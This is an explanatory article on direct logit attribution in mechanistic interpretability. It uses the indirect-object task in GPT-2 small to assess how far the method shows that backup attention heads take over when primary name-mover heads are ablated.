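# Direct logit attribution as evidence that backup attention heads take over from primary ones

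## What direct logit attribution measures

Direct logit attribution splits a language model's score for a possible next word into the amounts that the model's separate parts add to it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a network's internal numbers to try to work out how the network arrives at its output. For example, one part of the model might add 1.3 to the score of the right answer while another subtracts 0.7. The contributions of all the parts sum to the score.

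Researchers have used direct logit attribution to explain an odd finding. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a few attention heads (units that copy information from one word's position to another's) supply most of the score for the right answer on a simple grammatical task. When researchers disable these primary heads, the model still answers almost as well, and other heads that had contributed little, called backup heads, now contribute more. Researchers see this shift by comparing the contribution attributed to each head before and after the removal. How much the comparison proves depends on exactly what direct logit attribution measures.

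### The task and the score

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", its subject. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated the test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

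GPT-2 small does not produce a word directly. For each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) it computes a number, the logit. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit has no natural zero. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, who do attribute single logits, get round this by first subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary. A difference between two logits avoids the trouble altogether, because it equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

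logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

A logit difference, or margin, of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

The difference is also preferable because much of what raises the logit of "Mary" has nothing to do with who received the drink. A component that makes names in general more likely after "gave a drink to" raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so its effect cancels in the difference. Some irrelevant preferences remain, such as a preference for whichever name is more common in English. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that such preferences cancel on average if the data contain mirrored prompts, in which each candidate is the right answer as often as the wrong one. Drawing the names at random has much the same effect.

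Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by a mean margin of 3.56 across all sentences. The mean probability of the right name was 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names, which don't count toward the margin. A component that only raised the logits of all names equally would therefore get an attribution of zero.

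### The residual stream and its parts

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that has one running vector for each token of the text. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, which is a learned vector for the token plus another for its position, and each of the 12 layers then adds to it twice. The first addition comes from an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and the second from an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers and MLPs take their input from the stream, but nothing rescales it or applies a non-linear function to it between the first layer and the last, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. The model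 predicts the next word from the final stream at the last position only, which here is the token "to".

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, or 144 in all. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, multiplies the information at those positions by the weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an output matrix into the residual stream. Textbook descriptions stack the sums from all the heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed that this matrix splits into one block per head, and that multiplying each head's sum by its own block and adding the results gives the same output. Each head's contribution to the stream can therefore be measured separately. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero, so "9.6" means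 layer 9, head 6.

### From the stream to the margin

Two operations stand between the final stream and the logits. The first is a LayerNorm, which

1. subtracts from every entry of the vector the average of all its entries,
2. divides by the standard deviation of the entries, here written S and called the normalisation scale,
3. multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias.

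The second is the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised residual stream.

Three of these operations are harmless for bookkeeping. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the model could subtract each component's own average beforehand and get the same answer. Multiplying by fixed weights also distributes over a sum. The learned bias is a constant that the parts have no influence on. Elhage and colleagues describe how to fold all of this into the neighbouring matrices, so that only the division by S remains as a separate step. Let W_U from here on stand for the unembedding matrix after that folding, and let r be the final stream. Then

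margin = r · (W_U[right] − W_U[wrong]) / S + bias terms

Since r is the sum of the outputs c of all the components, the dot product splits up as well:

margin = Σ c · (W_U[right] − W_U[wrong]) / S + bias terms

Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. It measures how far the component's output points along the answer direction, W_U[right] − W_U[wrong]. The bias terms depend only on which two names are being compared. A bias inside an attention layer belongs to no single head, so it is listed separately. Many newer models, including Llama, use a variant called RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the average, which makes the derivation one step shorter.

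The equation is exact when S is taken from the run under study. It can't be relied on to predict the effect of removing a component, because S depends on the whole residual stream, and removing one component changes the divisor for all the others. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda speak of treating LayerNorm as linear *on a given input*.

Published attributions differ in how they handle the final LayerNorm. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, project each head's output onto the answer direction using the LayerNorm statistics of the same run, as in the formula above. After an ablation, they use the statistics of the ablated run. Wang and colleagues left the final LayerNorm out when they plotted heads' outputs against their attention. They acknowledged that the resulting numbers are not properly scaled, and reported that their attempts to include the LayerNorm gave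 similar correlations. Dropping only S does not change how heads rank within one run on one sentence, because every head has the same divisor, but S is needed when the entries have to add up to the margin or when one run is compared with another.

### A four-part example

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with four entries and no bias terms. The row of W_U for the right name is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the row for the wrong name is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the answer direction is (1, −1, 0, 0). Four components add to the stream: head A, which represents a primary head; head B, which contributes weakly; head N, which writes against the answer; and the rest of the model, treated as one component.

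| Component | Output | Output · (1, −1, 0, 0) | Attribution (÷ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, −1, 1, −3) | 4 | 1.33 |
| Head B | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Head N | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | −0.67 |
| Everything else | (0, −3, 2, 1) | 3 | 1.00 |
| Sum | (3, −3, 3, −3) | 6 | 2.00 |

The entries of the summed stream average zero and each has a square of 9, so their standard deviation, S, is 3. Dividing the stream by 3 gives (1, −1, 1, −1). The right name's logit is then 1 and the wrong name's is −1, so the margin is 2, which equals the sum of the four attributions.

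This example shares several features with real attributions. Head A's largest entries are its first and last, 3 and −3, but only the first bears on the answer. The last gets no credit, even though it increases S and a later component might use it. Percentages also need care. Head A's 1.33 is two thirds of the margin, but the positive contributions add up to 2.67, which is more than the whole margin because N's contribution is negative. Half of the margin comes from the line for everything else, which a chart of a few selected heads leaves out. In GPT-2 small, that line would cover 12 MLPs, the embeddings and the other heads.

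The answer direction can involve more than two tokens, which is more informative than any one pair when a task has dozens of possible answers. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku and projected its heads' outputs onto the logits of all the possible placements of a digit. They found heads that attend to a particular row, column or box, lower the logits of digits already there and raise those of digits still missing.

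A head's attribution can also be split by source token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives this decomposition by layer, head and source token, ignoring layer normalisation. For the Mary and John sentence, the split would show how much of head A's 1.33 came from the position of "Mary".

Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for direct logit attribution. They show where a head takes its information from, but the output matrix determines what the head adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, for example, contains heads that attend to the right name just as the primary heads do but lower its logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the same case for heads that retrieve facts from a long text without copying them word for word. Selecting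 heads by their attention misses these, so the paper proposes scoring each head by its contribution to the answer's logit.

### Direct and total effects

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect, which is the influence on the margin that passes through no later component. A component has this effect by adding to the residual stream along the answer direction. It can also influence the margin indirectly, by adding something that later components use. The total effect is the whole change in the output when a component is altered and everything after it is recomputed.

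Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have a small example that makes the distinction visible in an equation. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to the stream, computes

output = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The first layer, f₀, appears twice. As a separate term in the sum, f₀(x) goes straight to the output. Inside the brackets, it is part of the input to f₁. Direct logit attribution counts only the first as f₀'s contribution and attributes the second's effect through f₁ to f₁ itself.

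In GPT-2 small, the two effects can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest direct effects on the margin are all in layers 9 to 11. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 have weaker direct effects, but they supply the information that keeps the primary heads from attending to "John". When the researchers replaced the outputs of those four heads with outputs from sentences where the two names had swapped roles, the mean margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name led by about as much as the right one had before. Direct logit attribution assigns nearly all of that influence to other heads.

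The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures all three by substitution. To find the direct effect, it replaces a component's output in the final stream, just before the last normalisation, with the same component's output from another run. The other components' outputs stay the same, but the normalisation adjusts, so the result is close to but not identical to the projection at fixed S. The indirect effect can combine several kinds of change. Suppose that head A has a direct effect of 1.33 and that removing it lowers the margin by only 0.40. The indirect effect is then −0.93, whether a backup head made up the difference, a negative head weakened, or the scale changed.

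### Three ways to remove a head

Measuring a component's total effect requires an ablation, in which we replace the component's output, run the rest of the model, and measure how the margin changes. The result depends on the choice of replacement more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to the zero vector. It is the simplest choice and fits the arithmetic of attribution best, because it removes exactly the component's attribution when everything else, including S, is held fixed. Removing head A from the example this way leaves a margin of 0.67. But the rest of the model may never have received a zero vector in training. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy.

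Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of inputs. The choice of inputs determines what information the ablation removes. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in place of two. This average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not the information about which name. An average over the original kind of sentence would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer. Mean ablation can therefore remove less than a head's full attribution. If head A's average output had a projection of 0.67 onto the answer direction, mean ablation with the scale held fixed would remove only the remaining 0.67 of its attribution.

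Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. Rushing and Nanda took these inputs from unrelated passages in the models' training text. The replacement is a value the head actually produces, whereas a zero vector or an average may match none of its outputs. However, resampling adds noise because each replacement reflects the details of another text. For most heads, the replacement has almost no direct effect on the correct token's logit, so ablation should lower the head's direct contribution to that logit by roughly its original attribution.

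Gong and colleagues found that the choice of ablation method affected how well they could identify backup heads. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone and measured how well the ranking picked out the eight backup heads known from earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. For random replacements, they drew one per head and reused it in every condition, so that a difference between conditions could not come from a fresh draw.

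### Path patching

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits, rather than relying on projection. Ordinary patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input and lets the change spread to everything downstream. In path patching, each patch reaches only a single target, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains.

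1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and store what every component produces in both runs.
2. Run it again on the original sentence, with the chosen head's output taken from the altered version and every other head frozen at its original output.
3. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute in that run, and save the final stream.
4. Compute the logits from the saved stream and compare the margin with the original.

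A large drop means the head's information about the names was reaching the output independently of other heads. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the procedure to any set of paths through a network. Their version copies every component that feeds more than one later component, so that each recipient has a private copy of its input. The two-layer example then becomes

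output = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

with the same input in all four places. Substituting another input for x₁ alone tests the direct path from f₀ to the output. Substituting for x₃ alone tests the path through f₁, and substituting for both gives the total effect of f₀. The substitute can be another example from the data, a doctored version of the original, an average or a zero, so the three kinds of ablation have counterparts here. (Their "average total effect" is something larger, the effect of replacing the entire input at once.)

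Path patching and projection are both said to measure a head's direct effect, but they can give different numbers for the same head. Projection measures everything the head adds along the answer direction, while path patching measures how much that contribution differs between two inputs. If a head favours "Mary" over "John" by the same amount in every sentence, its direct effect is that full amount under projection and zero under path patching. The methods also treat MLPs differently. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, a "direct" path avoids other attention heads but may run through MLPs. The MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11 come after head 9.6, and path patching counts their response to the head's output as part of the head's direct effect, whereas projection counts it as part of the MLPs' direct effects. Path patching also recomputes the layer-norm scale, which projection holds fixed.

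Projection takes much less compute than path patching, because a single run gives the attribution of every component, whereas path patching needs a new run for each head. Projection also needs no second sentence, so researchers don't have to decide which one would be fair. This convenience largely explains why they usually compute attribution first.

### What a positive attribution leaves open

Head A's output added 1.33 to the right name's margin in that run. Attribution measures only the output vector, so it does not show why the head produced that output. Earlier heads may have steered it through what they wrote to the stream, as happens with the primary heads in GPT-2 small, or it may have identified the right name without their help. It may even favour that name in every sentence.

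The number also doesn't measure what would happen without the head. Subtracting 1.33 from the margin gives the right prediction only if removing A would leave the scale and every later component's output unchanged. Later heads take their input from a stream that includes A's output, so they may behave differently without it. Head B's attribution is 0.33 in the intact run, but it could stay there or rise to 1.50 after A is removed. A later component may also have been cancelling part of A's output in the intact run, in which case A's entry was already too high.

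For these reasons, researchers in 2026 tend to use the method as a first scan to pick out candidates for an intervention. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied wrong plus and minus signs in the worked mathematics of five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Their score was the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. Attribution assigned most of this score to a handful of MLP layers near the end of each network, except in Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, where the credit was spread over much of the last part of the network. They then wrote, "DLA credit is correlational, so we ablate", and the results differed between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, ablating the five chosen layers together cut the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals. In Phi-4, ablating the fifteen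 layers with the most credit cut the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits, out of a median lead of 17.8.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Phi-4 result to redundancy, with many layers writing the same sign and the remaining ones compensating for those removed. That may well be right, but their ablation replaced each layer's output with its mean, and Phi-4 had written a minus in 181 of its 211 determinant errors. If the means came from cases like these, they would also have pushed towards minus, and the ablation would have left that push in place. Substituting outputs from cases where the model wrote a plus would help distinguish the two explanations.

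## How backup heads were found in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while mapping the circuit behind the Mary and John task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together produce one behaviour. The researchers worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that directly influenced the ones they had already identified. The finished circuit has 26 attention heads. Eight are backups, which the researchers found only when they checked whether they had missed anything.

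### The three primary heads

"Interpretability in the Wild" began by path patching each head's direct route to the logits at the last token, "to". Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the correct name's logit margin over the other name, so these heads had been helping. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the margin.

"Interpretability in the Wild" examined where heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 take their information from, because a drop in the margin doesn't show how a head helps. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more attention they gave a name, the further their output pointed along that name's row of the unembedding matrix, with a correlation above 0.81.

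To find out whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Pass it through the head's weights as if the head attended to that position alone.
3. Convert the result to logits.
4. Count how often the name is among the five highest.

Over 1,000 samples, all three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output, the two negative heads scored 98%, so these heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all five heads the same way from the model's weights.

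### Removing all three at once

Each type of head in the circuit included several heads that did much the same job, so the first search might have missed some name movers. To check, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name movers together, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 of the original 3.56.

Repeating the path patching in the ablated model identified which components kept the margin up, which the margin alone can't show. Heads that had contributed only slightly before the ablation were now the main contributors. The negative heads also reduced the margin less, and head 10.7, which normally suppresses names that earlier heads are already predicting, began to increase it.

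Some heads with a positive effect already belonged to another group, the layer 7 and 8 heads that steer the primaries away from "John", so Wang and colleagues excluded them. Of the rest, they kept the eight whose effect on the margin exceeded 2%. They called the choice arbitrary and said the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. They selected heads by their effect after the ablation, without requiring that effect to have grown.

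### Eight heads under one label

The eight heads behave quite differently from one another in the intact model. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the circuit loses when each is removed, keeping every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. In the first six rows of the table, the three primaries are already gone, and each further head stays out once removed.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Circuit's margin before and after removal |
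|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a primary head | 2.11 → 1.88 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a primary head | 1.88 → 1.65 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 1.65 → 1.49 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a primary head | 1.49 → 1.37 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the wrong name and favours it | 1.37 → 0.95 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the repeated name and writes negatively | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a primary head | 0.45 → 0.41 |
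| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.45 → 0.41 |

For 9.0 and 11.9, the researchers had also removed the negative heads, so those two rows aren't comparable with the others. Removing 11.2 caused the largest loss in the table, even though that head favours the wrong name in the intact model. The order of removal may explain part of this, since 11.2 could have been compensating for the seven heads removed before it.

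A head can respond only to ablations in earlier layers, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Ablating 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 therefore cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. The measured effect of 9.0 or 9.7 can change only if later MLPs or the final LayerNorm process the same output differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three.

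This also helps with an inconsistency about head 9.7. The paper's main text describes it as copying the repeated name, "John", while the appendix describes it as writing negatively. Copying "John" would lower the margin, but 9.7 was listed because its effect was positive, and its output is the same before and after the ablation. The appendix is therefore more likely to be right. Head 9.7 seems to help by lowering the logit for "John", which is not what a name mover does.

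"Backup" began as a label for an effect measured in the ablated model, and the heads with this label don't share one mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a backup head more narrowly, as one that responds to the ablation of another head by imitating it. Head 9.7 meets neither part of this definition. For backups downstream of the name movers, the paper's analysis of the weights suggests how the imitation could work. These heads attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied, so when the name mover is ablated, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

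The backups do more than replace ablated heads. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and backups also help to predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw the backups moving names with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, bypassing everything in between, the backups began to move names. So at least some of the backups have the same ability as the primaries but don't use it much on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

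### Would direct logit attribution have found the same heads?

The original evidence that backup heads take over came from two rounds of path patching, one before ablating the primary heads and one after. Direct logit attribution is closely related but might have given a different list of backup heads, because it leaves out a head's effect through later MLPs.

In practice the two methods mostly agree. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, applies direct logit attribution to eight sentences of this type. In the intact model, heads 9.6 and 9.9 stand out as strongly positive and 10.7 and 11.10 as strongly negative. Head 10.0 does not stand out in the same way, although path patching had put it among the top three. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projection with path patching on a year-completion task. The two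 methods led to the same conclusions but gave different effect sizes, which matters when a label depends on a 2% cut-off.

In the most direct comparison for the backups, Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much each head's direct contribution to the margin changed when they ablated the primaries. The ranking picked out the eight documented backups with a score of 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By their count, the eight heads' combined attribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Nearly all of that rise must come from the six heads in layers 10 and 11, since heads 9.0 and 9.7 can gain only through the normalisation scale. The high score shows that the methods agree, but not that the eight were the right heads to label, because the ranking was scored against the 2022 list.

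### The completeness criterion

The backup heads exposed a weakness in faithfulness, a common test of whether a circuit on its own performs about as well as the whole model. Let F(M) be the model's mean margin and F(C) the mean margin when all heads outside circuit C are mean-ablated. For the 26-head circuit, |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the full margin. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads did better, with a gap of only 0.1, so the test did not reveal that any heads were missing.

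Wang and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and joins their results with an OR, so that either one is enough for the right answer. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if C₁ is then disabled, the explanation predicts failure, while the model goes on answering through C₂. They therefore proposed a further criterion, completeness, which requires that for every subset K of the circuit's components

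| F(C \ K) − F(M \ K) | is small,

where "\ K" means that the components in K have been knocked out. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If the imaginary model has a margin of 3 whenever either circuit works and 0 otherwise, then choosing K = C₁ gives |0 − 3| = 3, the worst possible score.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full circuit performed similarly to the model, while the smaller circuit did much worse. They also searched for the heads with the most effect, adding them one at a time to the removed set K. This search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These subsets mixed heads of several types and were hard to interpret. Adding the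 eight backup heads had fixed the most obvious omission in the explanation, but it was still incomplete.

Gong and colleagues retested the case where K is the three primaries, comparing how much margin the circuit and the model each lose. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they added eight heads chosen by their own method to the circuit without backups, the difference fell to 0.24. Another selection of eight heads gave a difference of 0.18, but knocking out those heads changed the model's output quite differently from knocking out the documented backups. A small difference shows that the circuit loses about as much margin as the model does, which can happen with the wrong heads.

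*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis to three kinds of connection, called AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs. The paper judges a circuit by how much removing it damages the model. If the circuit contains only one input of an OR gate, the other input keeps the gate working after the removal, so adding the missing input to the circuit increases the damage. Adding a missing input also increases the damage for an ADDER gate. With an AND gate, removing one input already disables the gate, so this test can't show that the other input is missing from the circuit.

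The logits of GPT-2 small are closer to an ADDER than to an OR, because the heads' outputs are summed before the logits are computed. If the other inputs to this sum had stayed fixed, ablating the primary heads would have removed their whole contribution. The loss was only 5%, so something downstream responded to the ablation.

### Does dropout cause backup heads?

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. The network then can't rely on any one value, so training may favour having another head that can do the same job. They did not test this hypothesis.

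Later work shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. When they ablated one attention layer on factual prompts, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the predicted word. Because they ablated whole layers, the result doesn't show that individual backup heads form without dropout. Rushing and Nanda provide closer evidence from Pythia, a family of open models, where they found that other components partly make up for the loss of single heads. McDougall and colleagues report that the Pythia models they examined were trained without dropout. However, some of the compensation in Pythia comes from the final normalisation rather than from backup heads.

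Arora suggested in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, that dropout was responsible for backup heads. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the 2022 paper, replied that he had looked for compensation in GPT-Neo and had the impression that it still occurs. GPT-Neo is about the size of GPT-2 small and apparently had no dropout in training.

Dropout could still make backups more common or more effective. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that facts were easier to edit in models trained without dropout, once the models were large enough. The paper suggests this is because dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which would be a similar kind of redundancy. But this is also a hypothesis, and it concerns stored facts rather than attention heads.

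A better test would compare two models that differ only in dropout. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared such a pair, two versions of Pythia-160M, and found signs of greater redundancy in the unembedding matrix of the version trained with dropout. One could test the 2022 guess directly by ablating the most important heads for some task in both versions and measuring how much of the lost performance the remaining heads recover.

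## The shift from primary to backup heads in numbers

Gong and colleagues removed the same three primary heads as Wang and colleagues did in 2022, but measured the outcome with direct logit attribution instead of path patching. The attributions add up to the margin, so any contribution lost from the primary heads must appear as a gain elsewhere or as a loss of margin.

### Before and after the ablation

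The prompts followed the pattern of the Mary and John sentence, with other names, places and objects. Gong and colleagues drew 96 for each of four random seeds, zero-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, and projected every head's output at the last token onto the answer direction. They divided each projection by the normalisation scale of its own run, then summed the resulting attributions within three groups of heads.

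| Source | Intact | Primaries ablated | Change | Change as a share of 2.519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 | −100% |
| Eight backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 | +44% |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 | +46% |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 | −2% |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 | −11% |

Gong and colleagues report the two margins and the totals for the heads. The other figures in the table are calculated from their averages. "Everything else" is the part of the margin that the heads don't account for, which includes the MLPs, the embeddings and the biases.

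The primary heads had been adding 2.519 logits. Increases in the backup heads replaced about 44% of that, and increases in the other heads replaced about 46%. The margin fell by about 11% of the 2.519 logits. These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the contribution from everything else fell a little. The drop is also 11% of the original margin, but only because the primary heads' total was almost as large as the margin.

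The head totals varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.17, far less than the gains of the backups and of the other heads. The change of 0.043 in everything else is too small to interpret, and it doesn't show that the ablation had no effect on the MLPs, since some may have gained while others lost. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility for attention heads in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. After they removed the main answer-supplying heads from a 12-billion-parameter model, the contributions of the other attention heads (leaving out those that suppress the answer) rose by only 0.07 logits in total. But when they kept 34 of those heads from changing, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Opposing changes that partly cancel in the total could explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this, and the 0.30 also includes effects on later components.

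The same paper writes the balance sheet as an equation:

loss of margin = attribution removed − weakened suppression − net gain of all other components − normalisation term

Gupta and colleagues divide by the intact run's scale both before and after the ablation, so they can count the effect of normalisation separately. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, they zeroed ten heads and found that the margin stayed 0.97 logits above what the lost attribution predicted. Negative heads, which suppress the answer, accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the other components accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The totals for GPT-2 small can't be split this way, because the 133 other heads include the negative heads and the change of scale affects every row.

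### From the totals to a hand-off

The loss was small even though the primary heads contributed 2.519 logits to a margin of 2.574, according to their attributions in the intact model. If nothing else had changed, ablating them would have left a margin of 0.055, and the right name would have gone from about 13 times as probable as the wrong one to about equally probable. Instead, it remained about 10 times as probable, so changes elsewhere in the model added 2.235 logits.

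The experimenters set the three primary heads' outputs to zero, and a zero vector has a projection of zero, so these heads' attribution would have vanished even in a model with no backup heads. Their drop to zero is therefore not evidence that backup heads take over. Zeroing the outputs removes three bars from the chart while eight others grow, which makes the result look like a transfer from one group to the other.

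Because the entries must add up to the margin, once we know that the margin fell by only 0.284, we also know that the remaining entries gained 2.235 between them. Attribution shows where that gain occurred. The eight backups gained 0.139 each on average, about 16 times the average of the other 133 remaining heads. This concentration is the evidence that particular heads replace the primaries, since the gain could instead have been in the MLPs or spread evenly over all 141 remaining heads at about 0.016 each.

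It is also evidence that the backups provide only about half of the replacement. The other heads gained slightly more in total than the backups, and Gong and colleagues don't break that gain down by head. Some of it comes from negative head 10.7, which was repeatedly among the eight heads whose attribution rose most. Some may come from backups missing from the 2022 list.

The total for the other heads changes from −0.773 to +0.392, but this does not prove that some of them began to write for the answer, because weaker negative heads could produce the same change. For example, if the negative heads contributed −1.90 in the intact model and then weakened to −0.74, while the remaining heads stayed at +1.13, the total would go from −0.77 to +0.39.

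### Other reasons for an attribution to rise

"Hand-off" implies that a head has started to do some of the primaries' work. At least four other processes can also raise an attribution after an ablation:

- A head that was writing against the answer writes against it less. This could affect the backups' total as well as that of the other heads, since backup 11.2 favours the wrong name in the intact model.
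- The normalisation scale shrinks, which enlarges every attribution in the ablated run. A uniform rescaling can't explain the table, however, because it would leave every total with its original sign.
- A later component had been erasing part of what the primaries wrote. With less to erase, its own attribution rises even though it adds no information about the answer.
- The ablation disturbs the model, and many heads change their outputs regardless of which heads are missing.

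Gong and colleagues tested the last possibility by removing other sets of heads. For every remaining head, they measured how much its own ablation changed the model's predictions, first with the set intact and then with it removed. They ranked the heads by how much this effect increased. When the set was the three primaries, the ranking picked out the documented backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.43 for random sets of three heads whose removal lowered the margin by about as much, and 0.54 for other heads from the primaries' layers. Removing the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the primaries lowered the margin by much more, 1.31 logits, but the score was only 0.69.

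A stricter version used the 16 triples, out of 5,000 random ones, that best matched the primary heads in lost margin, effect on the predicted probabilities, and depth. On two fresh sets of prompts, these triples scored about 0.40 on average, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 for the primary heads.

This is good evidence that the backups' change depends on which heads are missing, although it concerns the effect of ablating the backups, not their attribution. The matching is also weak because it equates the sets by the damage that remained after the rest of the model had adjusted. Removing the primaries took away 2.519 logits of direct contribution, but the net loss was 0.284. A random set of three heads with about the same net loss may have contributed far less to begin with, so removing it may have disturbed the model much less. A fair match would need three other heads that write as much towards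 the answer, and GPT-2 small may not have them.

### Choosing heads by the quantity under test

Researchers select primary heads because they write towards the answer. Removing these heads should lower the answer's score almost automatically, whatever job they do, so citing the drop as proof of their role is somewhat circular.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* addresses this objection for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. The paper scores each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the tokens that state the fact, minus what it adds from an equal length of other text. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. As a control, the researchers ablated the lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as also contributing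 strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from the other text. Performance stayed close to normal, about the same as after ablating random heads. It should have dropped if any large contribution to the answer were enough to make a head look important.

The control is less decisive than it looks because a head also gets a low score if it attends to the fact and writes against the answer, as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do with names. Removing a head that suppresses the answer should not harm retrieval. The 50 lowest scores were all negative in every model, but they don't measure the heads' total contributions. A stronger control would use only heads with a large positive total contribution that comes from outside the fact.

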